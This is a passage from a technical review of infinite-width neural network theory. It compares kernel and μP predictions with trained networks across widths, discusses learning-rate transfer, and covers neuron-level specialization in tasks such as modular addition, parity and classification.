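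The experimenter fixes the task, the depth, the order of the training examples and the number of training steps, and chooses a scaling such as μP. They then train the network at several widths, say 64, 128, 256 and 512, and compare an observable across them. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) call an observable consistent if, beyond some width, its values all lie within a small interval with high probability. In practice, they check that the observable differs less and less between successive widths, and that its value steadily approaches the widest network's as width increases.

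These experiments use the widest network in place of the infinite one, which makes the error look smaller than it is. Suppose an observable differs from its infinite-width limit by c/N, where N is the width, and the widest network has 512 neurons per layer. A network of width 256 then differs from the limit by c/256 but from the widest network by only c/512, so the measured error is half the true error. If the difference shrinks as N^(−1/4) instead, the measured error is only 16% of the true error.

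Shrinking differences between successive widths don't prove that a limit exists. Differences of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without bound. The experiment also can't reveal behavior that appears only above the largest width tested.

Agreement between widths also doesn't show that the theory's equations are correct. If networks of width 256 and 512 behave alike, width hardly matters in this range, but a theorist could still have calculated the infinite-width limit incorrectly. In the kernel regime, researchers can compute the infinite-width prediction even for realistic datasets, so the early experiments could test the theory itself.

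### Early tests of kernel predictions

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared finite networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color images in ten classes. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, had eight layers of 512 channels. The number of channels is the convolutional equivalent of width. Some convolutional networks passed the activations at every position to the output layer, and others averaged them over positions first. All networks in the table trained with small learning rates and no weight decay.

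| Architecture | Finite network | Infinite width, NTK | Infinite width, NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, positions kept | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, positions averaged | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The kernels were about ten points more accurate than the finite networks in the first two rows and two to three points less accurate in the last. For fully connected networks, most of the gap came from randomness. Kernel regression gives the average prediction over random starts, whereas a single network's prediction also depends on its own start. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 networks, the gap closed. In the last row, averaging increased the finite networks' lead over the best kernels, so randomness can't explain the difference there.

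Even wide networks also stopped matching the infinite-width predictions under common training practices, such as a learning rate above the stability threshold or weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. In convolutional networks that keep positional information, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy by a further 10 to 15 points, above that of the kernels.

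When an image shifts, the activations of a convolutional layer shift with it. One experiment tested whether this property helps trained networks handle shifted images. In the kernel limit of networks that keep positions, the property provably has no effect on the output. Consistent with this, the accuracy of wide networks on shifted images fell as fast as that of fully connected networks. A network with 128 channels, trained with weight decay, handled the shifts much better. The comparison changed both width and weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width. Still, an auditor who relied on the kernel limit would have misjudged how the narrower network handles shifted images.

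Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, tested how depth and the size of the starting weights affect how much the NTK changes during training. They trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 256 on 128 images of handwritten digits. With small starting weights, the NTK changed little at any depth, as kernel theory assumes, but most 20-layer networks never reached a low training loss. With large starting weights, deeper networks could still learn, but their NTK changed substantially, so kernel theory described them less accurately.

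Vyas and colleagues cite several papers from 2020 to 2022 that found the NTK limit insufficient for realistic networks. In their own widening experiment on CIFAR-10, similar to that of Atanasov and colleagues, the NTK adapted less to the task as the network widened under the kernel scaling, which suggests why the limit is insufficient. Under μP, both the test loss and the kernel approached their limits at smaller widths.

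Some work on language models still assumes the kernel regime. In *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, Yang (2025) uses this assumption to derive how a transformer's error falls as computation increases, but acknowledges a report that NTK predictors can miss some measured scaling exponents.

The kernel regime is more plausible in fine-tuning, where developers train a pretrained model a little further on a smaller dataset, because the weights may move very little. Yang mentions earlier work that used the NTK to study the fine-tuning of language models, but no general result shows that fine-tuning stays in this regime. Even if the kernel stays constant, it reflects what the model learned in pretraining, so one has to compute it from the model itself rather than from the infinite-width formula for random weights. The resulting explanation is a linear approximation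 around the pretrained weights, not an infinite-width limit. An auditor can test whether this approximation applies by comparing the NTK before and after fine-tuning.

### Consistent behavior in networks that learn features

Vyas and colleagues asked whether networks of realistic width behave like their feature-learning limit. They used μP and mostly avoided repeating data, as in large language model training. Their main experiments used two image datasets and one text dataset. The networks included ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual convolutional network, and a four-layer transformer that learned to fill in hidden words.

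| Training data | Network | Amount of training | Width needed for near-consistent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes with randomly altered images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | Transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

These are ordinary widths. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

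Vyas and colleagues also found agreement on single inputs. They tracked the logit of the correct answer for a fixed test image or hidden word throughout training, and the curves were nearly the same in the wider networks. The root-mean-square distance between each network's correct-answer logits and those of the widest network shrank steadily with width.

They compared internal representations using the kernel of each layer and the distribution of preactivations, the numbers that enter the neurons' nonlinear functions. Before training, the preactivations followed a normal distribution, as infinite-width theory predicts for random weights. After training on CIFAR-5m, the distribution in the last part of the ResNet was clearly no longer normal, but it had almost the same shape at every large width. Frozen features can't explain this agreement, because training had changed the features. In the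 transformer, the preactivations stayed closer to a normal distribution, although its mean and variance changed.

The transformers also developed similar attention matrices, which determine how much information each position in a text takes from every other position. These matrices matched more closely as the networks got wider, and the networks' kernels converged too.

With a large learning rate and small batches of examples, the loss jumps up and down from step to step. Under μP, even these jumps were nearly the same across widths early in training when the networks received the same batches in the same order. Under standard scaling, the jumps differed between widths, and at some learning rates certain widths failed to train at all.

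This is good evidence that one description can cover a wide range of widths for average losses and typical outputs, but it is weaker evidence for rare outputs. The ImageNet test set had 1,024 images, and the distance between transformers was measured on only 100 test points. If a failure occurs on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of containing no such input.

The kernel comparison can also miss a single input that two networks may treat completely differently. Vyas and colleagues measured kernel similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts averages from two kernels and calculates how similar their entries are, with 1 meaning identical up to scale. Suppose two networks represent 999 of 1,000 inputs identically, but one of them places the last input among unrelated ones. Only 1,999 of the million kernel entries differ, so if all entries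 have a similar size, the CKA is still about 0.998.

### Where the widths diverge

On harder tasks such as ImageNet and Wikitext-103, all but the narrowest networks had almost the same loss early in training. Later, the narrower networks fell behind the wider ones, starting with the narrowest. GPT-2-style language models trained on web text followed the same pattern. A network wide enough to match its infinite-width limit after 10,000 steps may therefore be too narrow to match it after 100,000.

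Vyas and colleagues split the remaining difference into two parts. The first is the variance between random initializations, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The second is the shift that remains after averaging many networks, which they call the bias of narrower width. On ImageNet, averaging three networks gave most of the possible improvement.

Calculated corrections predict a bias, and these experiments showed that it was much larger than the variance at small widths. A single wide network had a lower loss than an average of several narrower ones, and the gap was larger on harder tasks.

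The bias seems to arise because narrower networks learn more of the target slowly. In a simple model in the kernel regime, the eigenvalues of the average NTK hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks a larger share of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, and the squared error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−2λt). At t = 5, the error along the first is almost gone, while 37% remains along the second. If 10% of the target lies along the second eigenvector in the wide network and 20% in the narrow one, the remaining losses are 3.7% and 7.4% of their starting value. Averaging narrow networks doesn't remove this bias, since they all learn that part of the target slowly. The final kernels of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar pattern.

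The losses late in training also contradict the simplest finite-width calculations. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the formula

loss = C N^(−β) + D

fitted the training losses very well. This supports the existence of a limit, since D is the loss at infinite width. But β depended on the task and differed clearly from 1, the value that an expansion around the mean-field limit predicts for its first correction.

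Assuming β = 1, so that the gap to the infinite-width loss shrinks as 1/N, can make the widest network look closer to the limit than it is. Suppose the losses at widths N, 2N and 4N are 3.40, 3.30 and 3.23. Under the 1/N rule, the second drop would be half the first, and the loss would still have to fall by as much as in the last step, 0.07, to a limit of 3.16. But the second drop is 0.7 times the first, so β is about 0.5. If this pattern continues, the limit is about 3.07, and the widest network is 0.16 above it, more than twice as far as the 1/N rule suggests.

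### Repeated passes over the data

Networks of different widths differed more when they saw the same examples many times. Vyas and colleagues trained ResNets repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. The training losses still differed between the largest widths they tried, even after averaging over random starts. These losses were close to zero, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, where 0.001 and 0.0001 are as far apart as 1 and 0.1. On test images, however, the differences vanished as the networks became wider.

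That good result on test images depended on clean data. In a second experiment, with 50,000 images and noise in half of the labels, the test losses varied strongly with width, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. On ImageNet, the training curves for different widths of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, separated sharply after about five passes through the data, when the networks began to overfit.

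When the training labels are clean, a width-independent description may still help an auditor predict the average loss on new images after many passes through the training data. It is less reliable for questions about memorization, such as how confidently a network reproduces a particular training label, because memorization depends on how closely the network fits its training set.

All these experiments compare widths after the same number of training steps, and Vyas and colleagues make no claim about training that gets longer as networks get wider. Developers of language models usually train larger models for longer. One common rule is to use 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per weight. At fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so under this rule doubling the width quadruples the training text. Wider networks stay close to the limit for longer, but these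 experiments don't show whether a network twice as wide does so for four times as long.

### Carrying learning rates from small to large language models

In a different kind of width experiment, language-model developers save money by searching for the best learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. *Towards Guided Descent*, a 2025 review, describes early successes in transferring learning rates from 13 million to 350 million weights for BERT, and from 40 million to 6.7 billion for GPT-3. The GPT-3 search cost 7% as much as training the large model.

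According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), researchers conjectured that μP makes learning rate transfer possible because of feature learning in its infinite-width limit. If so, every successful transfer would be some evidence for the limit. Recent experiments suggest that transfer may succeed for other reasons.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how much each training step changed a layer's output in LLaMA-style language models. For a single layer,

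relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio measures how much better the update lines up with a layer's inputs than the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random and line up poorly, while the updates line up well. The derivation of μP assumes that the ratio stays proportional to √N throughout training, where N is the network's width. A network 16 times as wide then has a ratio four times as large, so μP makes the relative change in its weights four times smaller.

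In the experiments, this assumption held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, so the smaller weight changes prescribed by μP would have made the wide network's representations change too slowly.

Whether learning rates transferred across widths depended on weight decay. With AdamW, the relative change in the weights per step eventually settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative change becomes a quarter as large, and learning rates transferred poorly in long runs. A variant called independent weight decay multiplies λ by 16, which keeps the relative change the same at both widths. Learning rates then transferred well, because weight decay cancelled the part of μP's scaling that no longer suited the network.

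The alignment assumption can fail because real batches are large compared with the width. When a network trains on a batch, its output on each token changes because of that token and all the others. For a batch of B unrelated tokens and a network of width N, the combined effect of the other tokens is about √(B/N) times the effect of the token itself. The infinite-width limit keeps B fixed while N grows, so this interference vanishes. The LLaMA experiments had about a million tokens per batch and at most 6,144 inputs per layer, which makes √(B/N) about 13. Real tokens are related, especially early in training, which delays the problem.

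Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's learning-rate scaling helps in practice mainly by acting as extra warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. In some of their experiments, transfer was similarly good with an explicit warmup schedule and no μP scaling, though training was somewhat less stable at high learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that transfer under μP works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

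The LLaMA experiments still support some width-independent description, since the representations changed at a similar rate at both widths when the learning rate transferred. But this happened because weight decay overrode the rule derived from the limit. The prediction was right, but the explanation behind it didn't hold in the network, so it wasn't faithful by the standard used here.

### How little of the theory transfer needs

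Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which parts of μP matter. They trained GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps, with one random start per setting. In their setup, μP differs from standard scaling in four ways, and they tried all 16 combinations of these differences.

Most of μP's benefit came from one change, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer. This layer is a table that gives each token a list of N numbers, where N is the network's width. In a hidden layer, each neuron adds up N inputs, so the learning rate must fall as 1/N to keep the total change stable. Looking up a row in a table involves no such sum, but standard scaling still divides the embedding learning rate by N. A model of width 2,048 therefore learns its embeddings at a sixteenth of the rate used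 at width 128, which slowed training and made it unstable. Correcting that rate made standard scaling about as good as μP for transfer.

Kalra and Barkeshli measured only the final loss. They used it to calculate how predictable the loss was across widths, how much a slightly wrong learning rate would increase the loss in larger models, and what loss very wide models would reach. These numbers are useful for training, but they don't describe individual outputs or representations.

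When the amount of text grew with model size, the choice of scaling made little difference to the predicted loss of very wide models, except for two unstable variants. However, transfer became less robust as weight decay increased. Kalra and Barkeshli attribute this to μP's assumption that the number of steps stays fixed as width grows.

Other experiments also found transfer outside the conditions of the theory, or found its limits:

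- *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks. The best learning rate rose slightly with width both under μP and under a simpler scaling that lacks its guarantee of feature learning. Transfer worked reasonably well under both.
- *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) measured the validation loss of similar models. The best peak learning rate carried over to other widths, but longer training required a lower one.
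- In an image-classification test in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked when the larger model had the same depth as the small one. In a much deeper model, it led to lower training accuracy than the alternatives, probably because the steps were too large.

Successful learning-rate transfer doesn't show which infinite limit applies. In *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li presents preliminary evidence of transfer in networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. In that limit, the kernels change during training but remain random instead of approaching fixed values. The updates to each layer are smaller than μP's definition of maximal feature learning requires. An auditor who knew only that the learning rate transferred couldn't tell whether the kernels should agree between random starts.

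Transfer experiments usually compare only the learning rate that gives the lowest loss at each width, and two models can share that learning rate but make different predictions. Vyas and colleagues compared logits and kernels, so their experiments are much stronger evidence for an infinite-width description than the success of μP in industry.

### Matching outputs and different working parts

Matching logits and kernels don't show which parts of a network perform a task. To find these parts, researchers often try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is enough to perform the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) restricted Pythia models, a family of open language models, to such circuits and compared their internal representations with those of the full models. The median similarity, measured by CKA, was at least 0.98 for models with up to a billion weights and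 0.93 for one with 1.4 billion. If a model can lose the components outside a circuit and still have nearly the same kernel, a CKA of 0.98 between two widths can't show that both use the same circuit.

The answer may depend on how finely one divides the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, within one model, circuits made of individual neurons vary more from example to example than circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. It leaves open whether this changes in larger models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how language models encode concepts such as toxicity and found that the circuits differed between prompts but shared a core. The most important features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Networks of different widths might also share a core, but neither paper tested this.

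A width experiment can compare statistics about neurons, though it can't match the neurons one by one. A researcher could delete each neuron separately at several widths and record the largest change in the output. If the largest change is 0.04 at width 256, 0.02 at 512 and 0.01 at 1,024, no neuron becomes more important as the network widens. If it stays at 0.04 at all three widths, the networks contain outlier neurons.

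The auditor should compare how much outputs differ between widths with how much they differ between random starts. Suppose two networks of width 2,048 with different starts disagree on 3% of inputs. If networks of widths 1,024 and 2,048 also disagree on 3%, the extra width has no visible effect on these answers, but if they disagree on 8%, it does. The test should include inputs where a failure would be serious, since a random sample will rarely contain them. An auditor who can't train a wider network than the one under study can still train narrower ones, but the conclusion then depends on extrapolating the trend. This is safest when the differences between widths are well below the tolerance and shrinking steadily.

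## Comparing theory and trained networks neuron by neuron

A theory that predicts the distribution of neurons can be checked against the weights of every neuron in a trained layer, which is a much stricter test than comparing outputs or kernels. Most such comparisons use two-layer networks and posterior sampling, in which gradient descent with weight decay and added noise runs until the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. Several theories correctly predict which kinds of neuron appear, but treating neurons as independent draws from one smooth distribution fails when a handful of them produce most of the network's output.

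### Deriving the rule for modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers n and m between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and has to output the remainder of n + m after division by p. With p = 401, the answer for 300 and 200 is 99. Networks trained on this task often show "grokking", which means that they fit the training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, start getting new examples right.

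*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives both the solution and its abrupt onset from a wide-network theory. Each hidden neuron in the network is described by two lists of p weights, u and v. The input has 2p entries, all zero except for two ones that mark n and m, so the neuron adds u(n) to v(m) and squares the sum.

The task has a symmetry, because shifting n or m only shifts the answer. This lets the theory split each list of weights into waves of different frequencies and treat each frequency separately. To see why waves are useful, suppose that u(n) = cos(2πkn/p + α) and v(m) = cos(2πkm/p + β), where k is a whole number. Squaring u(n) + v(m) produces several terms, and one of them is

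cos(2πk(n + m)/p + α + β),

which depends only on the sum n + m. The other terms cancel when the output weights combine neurons with many different phases α and β. Adding up the useful terms for all frequencies k = 1, …, p − 1, the output for a candidate answer q is proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). This sum is p − 1 if q is the right answer and −1 if it isn't.

Neel Nanda and co-workers had earlier found a trigonometric method of this kind by reverse-engineering a trained network. Dmitry and Lauren argue that the wide-network theory would have supplied it "for free", although the two versions differ in detail.

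### Why the waves appear abruptly

Let s be the squared amplitude of one wave in a neuron. In suitable units, the theory gives the negative log probability of s as

S(s) = p (s − g s² + s³).

The first term comes from weight decay. The second rewards waves that reduce the network's error, and its strength g rises as the training noise falls. The third is an additional penalty on large weights. Rubin and colleagues chose this penalty because it keeps the frequencies separate, and they report qualitatively similar results for a more natural one.

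At g = 2, the formula becomes S = p s(1 − s)², which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1, so a neuron is about equally likely to have no wave or a full one. With p = 401, a small change in g makes one much more likely than the other. Ignoring constant factors, a full wave is about 55 times less likely than no wave at g = 1.99 and about 55 times more likely at g = 2.01.

The change happens gradually as the noise level falls, because g also depends on the network's remaining error. When some neurons acquire waves, the error falls, which lowers g, so the other neurons no longer tend to acquire them. In this mixed phase, which spans a range of noise levels, just enough neurons have waves to keep g near 2. Water vapour condenses in a similar way, with each new droplet lowering the pressure that would produce more. In a numerical solution with p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase begins at a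 noise level of 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% in between.

The kernel limit has no such transition. Its kernel gives equal weight to (p − 1)² combinations of waves, but the task uses only p − 1 of them. Learning the task this way takes on the order of p² examples, which is practically the whole addition table, so the kernel can only memorize.

These results come from a limit in which the prime p grows and the width N increases as p⁴, while the noise and the output weights shrink. This differs from both the kernel limit and the ordinary mean-field limit of a fixed task. An auditor with one network and one value of p has to check whether the formulas are accurate at that size.

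### The fit to 200 sampled networks

Dmitry and Lauren describe the modular-addition theory as experimentally verified to extremely high precision. In the paper, though, the evidence for modular addition consists of numerical solutions, which agree with the cosine-shaped weights that Andrey Gromov reported from earlier experiments. The detailed comparison with newly trained networks is for a different task.

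In that task, the inputs are lists of 150 random numbers, and the target depends on a single hidden direction w*:

y = h − 0.3 (h³ − 3h), where h = w*·x.

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks of 700 neurons on 3,000 examples each, then measured the overlap of each of the 140,000 neurons' input weights with w*. The theory predicts that above a noise level of about 0.18 the overlaps form a single peak around zero. Below that level, two small extra peaks appear near 1 and −1, formed by neurons that have learned the hidden direction.

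The measured distributions matched this prediction well. When the researchers increased the width, input dimension and amount of data together, the match extended to increasingly rare overlaps. This is direct evidence that a wide-network theory can faithfully describe the distribution of neurons, including the parts that contain few neurons. The formulas are valid up to and just beyond the transition, and the largest deviations in the outputs occurred close to it.

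The extra peaks affect what the network can learn. A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part of the target, but these networks began to learn it with 3,000. Neurons first learn w* from the linear part, which is easy to learn, and the network can then use those neurons to learn the cubic part.

The theory doesn't reproduce the delay in grokking, since it assumes so much data that training and test error are the same. Rubin and colleagues studied the delay in a separate experiment with 600 examples and seven million passes through the data. As they narrowed the network from 2,800 neurons to 700, the side peaks grew, and at 700 neurons the test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau. So under this scaling, the narrower network was the one that learned the feature, and a theory of the widest network would not have predicted this.

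### Training new neurons against a trained population

One can also test a population of neurons without solving any equations. Dmitry and Lauren did this by training 2,048 new neurons separately, each to predict only the difference between the target and the trained network's output. Yet together the new neurons reproduced the network's own population, which forms a cloverleaf in the plane of input weights.

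It may seem strange that neurons trained on the leftovers should reproduce the whole function. A network with one output number and weight decay shows how this can happen. Let the target be 1, let the output f be the average of the neurons' values aᵢ, and let training minimize

½(1 − f)² + 0.05 × (average of aᵢ²).

At the minimum, every neuron satisfies aᵢ = (1 − f)/0.1. Since f is the average of the aᵢ, f ≈ 0.909 and the error is about 0.0909. A new neuron trained on this error alone, with the same weight decay, settles at 0.0909/0.1 = 0.909, so the average of the new neurons matches the original output. An incorrect f would fail this test. For example, if f were 0.5, each new neuron would settle at 5 instead of 0.5.

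The test is informative about the distribution of neurons at γ = 1 because the control, which used a background closer to the kernel limit, failed. The test relies on the assumptions that no single neuron noticeably changes the background and that one distribution describes all the neurons. The example published so far uses two-dimensional inputs, a bounded activation function and unlimited data.

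### Similar kernels and different codes

The second assumption can fail even in very wide networks. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, study networks with γ = 1 in a limit where the width and the number of training examples grow at a fixed ratio. They examine which classes activate each neuron, and call this the neuron's code.

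Their simplest task has three classes, containing a half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples. The inputs are mutually perpendicular and the classes are assigned at random, so nothing about an input hints at its class. For this kind of task, networks with different activation functions developed similar kernels but very different neurons:

| Activation function | Coding scheme | What individual neurons do |
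|---|---|---|
| Linear | Analog | Every neuron responds to all classes, with varying strength |
| Sigmoidal (levels off at 0 and 1) | Redundant | Large groups of neurons share each code |
| ReLU | Sparse | A few neurons respond to one class each, and the rest hardly distinguish classes |

As with the two-neuron networks at the start of this reference, the difference is not visible in the kernel. In a layer of 500 neurons, one neuron active at strength √500 adds as much to the kernel as 250 neurons each active at strength √2.

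In the linear network, learning strong features leaves the average prediction exactly the same as in the kernel limit and only reduces the variation between sampled networks. Most of the nonlinear networks' improvement over the kernel also came from this reduced variation. A layer can therefore have clear, readable codes without having learned a better rule.

The codes also depend on seemingly unimportant details, such as the numbers used to represent the labels. In the sigmoidal network, the desired output was 1 for the correct class and a lower number for the others. When the lower number was 0.1, six codes appeared, one for each single class and each pair of classes. Raising it to 0.5 eliminated the three single-class codes and introduced a new one, in which a small group of neurons responded to every class. A theory therefore needs to include the label values to get the codes right.

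For handwritten digits, the codes also appeared on test inputs. For three classes of small colour photographs, with only 100 training examples, the sigmoidal network had clear codes on the training images but not on new ones. A neuron's label can therefore depend on which inputs were used to assign it.

### Three neurons in 500

In the ReLU network with 500 neurons, three outlier neurons carried the three classes. Each had an activation of order √N and a readout weight, its weight to the output, of order √N as well. Its contribution to the output is therefore

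(√N × √N)/N = 1,

up to constants, at any width N. For N = 500, both factors are about 22.4. The remaining neurons, the bulk, all follow the same distribution and so have the same code, which isn't enough to tell the classes apart.

ReLU networks can have such neurons because their activations have no upper limit. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. One readout weight of √500 adds 500 to this sum, the same as 500 readout weights of 1, and the same comparison holds for the input weights. So the penalty doesn't rule out concentrating the task in one neuron. A sigmoidal neuron's activation never exceeds 1, so a single neuron would need a readout weight of 500 to replace 500 neurons with readout weights of 1. That would add 250,000 to the sum, 500 times as much as spreading the task across the 500 neurons.

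Removing one of the three outliers changes the output by an amount of order 1, however wide the network is, so the earlier bound of B/N is no longer useful.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derive these outliers in the infinite-width limit, so they aren't a finite-width effect. Their theory has separate equations for each of the few outliers and a smooth distribution for the other neurons. Its predictions closely matched the sampled readout weights. Averaging over neurons fails because three neurons are a vanishing share of the distribution ρ(a, w) but supply the part of the output that distinguishes the classes.

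Independent draws can't replace the outlier neurons. If each of 500 neurons independently had a 1 in 500 chance of becoming the outlier for a given class, that class would have no outlier in 37% of networks, and only about 5% of networks would have exactly one outlier for each of the three classes. The sampled networks that van Meegen and Sompolinsky show have exactly one outlier per class, on both the artificial task and the digits. The outliers must therefore be coordinated, unlike the neurons in the propagation-of-chaos theorems.

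Once a ReLU neuron had taken on a class, it kept that class for the rest of the sampling. In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer kept swapping codes while the overall mix of codes stayed the same. An auditor's labels for individual neurons in such a layer may be out of date after further noisy training, but a description of the population would still be correct.

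### Nine neurons in 512

A small group of neurons also learned the target in a parity task. Göring and colleagues used noisy gradient descent to train ReLU networks with 512 neurons on the parity of the first four of 35 positions. In a network that had learned the task, nine neurons were strongly correlated with the target, and only these nine had much larger weights on the four relevant positions than on the other 31.

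The paper compares such networks with its mean-field approximation, which determines the share m of the target that the network has learned from an equation of the form

m = (1 − m) R.

Here R measures how strongly the neurons correlate with the target, relative to the noise. In the kernel limit, the neurons keep their initial distribution, so R is fixed and m rises smoothly as the noise falls. In the mean-field approximation, the remaining error pulls neurons towards the target, which increases R and therefore m. This feedback makes learning start abruptly.

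The approximation predicts roughly when the transition happens as the amount of data grows or the noise falls. But after the transition, the test error of real networks fell much faster than the predicted error did. An auditor could use the theory to estimate whether a network of this kind has enough data to learn a feature, but not how well it performs afterwards.

### How a small head start becomes specialization

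The approximation fails because it draws all neurons from the same distribution and pushes them towards the target in the same average way. In the actual network, all neurons respond to the same remaining error, but those that happen to be slightly better aligned with the target receive larger updates. As they improve the output, the shared error shrinks, and weight decay pulls the weights of slower-growing neurons back towards zero. Göring and colleagues call this self-reinforcing input feature selection.

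A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. For a product of four inputs, the gradient on each relevant weight depends on the product of the other three. If all four weights equal α, then α grows at a rate of about α³. If one neuron starts at 0.11 and another at 0.10, the second is only at 0.23 when the first reaches 1. If the first neuron has by then removed most of the error, the second loses its signal and decays, so a 10% difference in starting weights determines which neuron specializes.

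To restore the fit, Göring and colleagues change the prior, the assumed distribution of the weights before training. The original prior penalizes large weights equally at every input position. The new one gives each position its own penalty, which adapts to the weights. With many neurons, it is approximately

penalty on position j = 1/(average squared weight on position j).

With 35 positions, the average squared weight starts at 1/35, so the penalty starts at 35. If the average on a relevant position rises fourfold, its penalty falls to about 9, which allows the weights to grow further. On irrelevant positions, the weights stay small and the penalty stays high. The neurons are still independent, but the distribution now has heavy tails, so a few neurons can be strongly aligned while most are not.

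With this change, the theory closely followed the networks' test error over a wide range of dataset sizes and noise levels. It also reproduced a region in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues also prove that, for unlimited data and a small initial difference between relevant and irrelevant positions, the noise level at which learning starts no longer depends on the input dimension d. In the plain approximation, that level falls as 1/√d, a factor of about 6 for d = 35.

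The modified theory predicts the test error well and correctly describes the feedback that favours relevant inputs. But the real networks had the same weight decay at every position, so the theory's adaptive penalty is a substitute for the competition between neurons. The theory is therefore a good guide to the learning curve and the general shape of the weights. It would be a poor guide to what happens when someone deletes one of the nine neurons and continues training, because the result depends on how the others compete to replace it.

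### A rule for how many neurons specialize

One experiment at width 512 can't show how the number of specialized neurons changes with width. It might stay at nine, remain at about 2% of the layer or do something in between. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, offer a way to estimate this with pen and paper. They describe the inputs to each neuron's activation function by one of three patterns:

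- **Unchanged Gaussian:** the neuron's input follows the normal distribution it would have in a random network, given the layer below.
- **Amplified Gaussian:** its input is still normal with mean zero, but it varies more strongly along a feature that is useful for the task.
- **Specialized:** its input is centred on a nonzero multiple of such a feature.

In the 2023 theory of grokking, for example, neurons have the amplified pattern before the transition, and some of them specialize afterwards.

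The rule for choosing between the patterns uses the probability that a network with random weights already computes the target. The negative log of this probability is called the energy, and it resembles the reduced entropy that Vaintrob and Hänni use. The number of training examples needed for learning is at least proportional to the energy. The rule is to estimate the energy for each combination of patterns and select the combination with the lowest.

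Consider a two-layer network that learns a cubic function of one hidden direction in d dimensions. Its activation function is erf, which is similar to tanh. Under standard scaling, random input weights have variance 1/d and random output weights have variance 1/N. If M neurons specialize on the hidden direction, there are two costs, leaving out constants:

- Aligning one neuron requires a weight of order 1 in a direction where random weights are about 1/√d. The negative log probability of this is of order d, so M neurons cost Md.
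- The M neurons share the output, so each needs an output weight of 1/M. This costs M × (1/M)² × N = N/M.

The total energy is therefore

E = Md + N/M,

which is lowest at M = √(N/d). For N = 10,000 and d = 100, this gives 10 specialized neurons and an energy of 2,000. With either one or 100 specialized neurons, the energy would be 10,100. If every neuron kept the unchanged pattern, it would be about d³, or a million. In experiments, the number of specialized neurons did grow in proportion to √(N/d).

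The same estimate shows when the kernel limit applies. At the best M, the energy is about √(Nd), which exceeds d³ only if N is larger than d⁵. For d = 100, the unchanged pattern has the lower energy only above 10 billion neurons. The kernel limit is correct for this family of networks, but nobody would train a network anywhere near that wide on this task.

The rule also makes it possible to compare how much a single neuron matters in different settings:

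| Setting | Number of neurons that carry the task | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal classifier, γ = 1 | Fixed share of N | Of order 1/N |
| erf network, cubic target, standard scaling | About √(N/d) | About √(d/N) |
| ReLU classifier, γ = 1 | Fixed number | Of order 1 |

In the middle row, removing one of 10 specialized neurons erases about a tenth of what the network has learned. A network 100 times as wide has 100 specialized neurons, and removing one still erases 1%. For a two-layer ReLU network that learns a parity, Rubin and colleagues predict a finite number of specialized neurons, as in the last row. This prediction fits the small group that Göring and colleagues found, but only experiments at several widths could confirm that the number stays constant as the network widens.

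### Widening one layer can move the feature

A network with three layers of weights has two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, and can learn the same cubic target by more than one mechanism. In one mechanism, the first hidden layer stays random and some neurons in the second specialize on the hidden direction, with an energy of about √(N₂d). In another, some neurons in the first hidden layer specialize on that direction and all neurons in the second shift slightly towards the complete target, with an energy of about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

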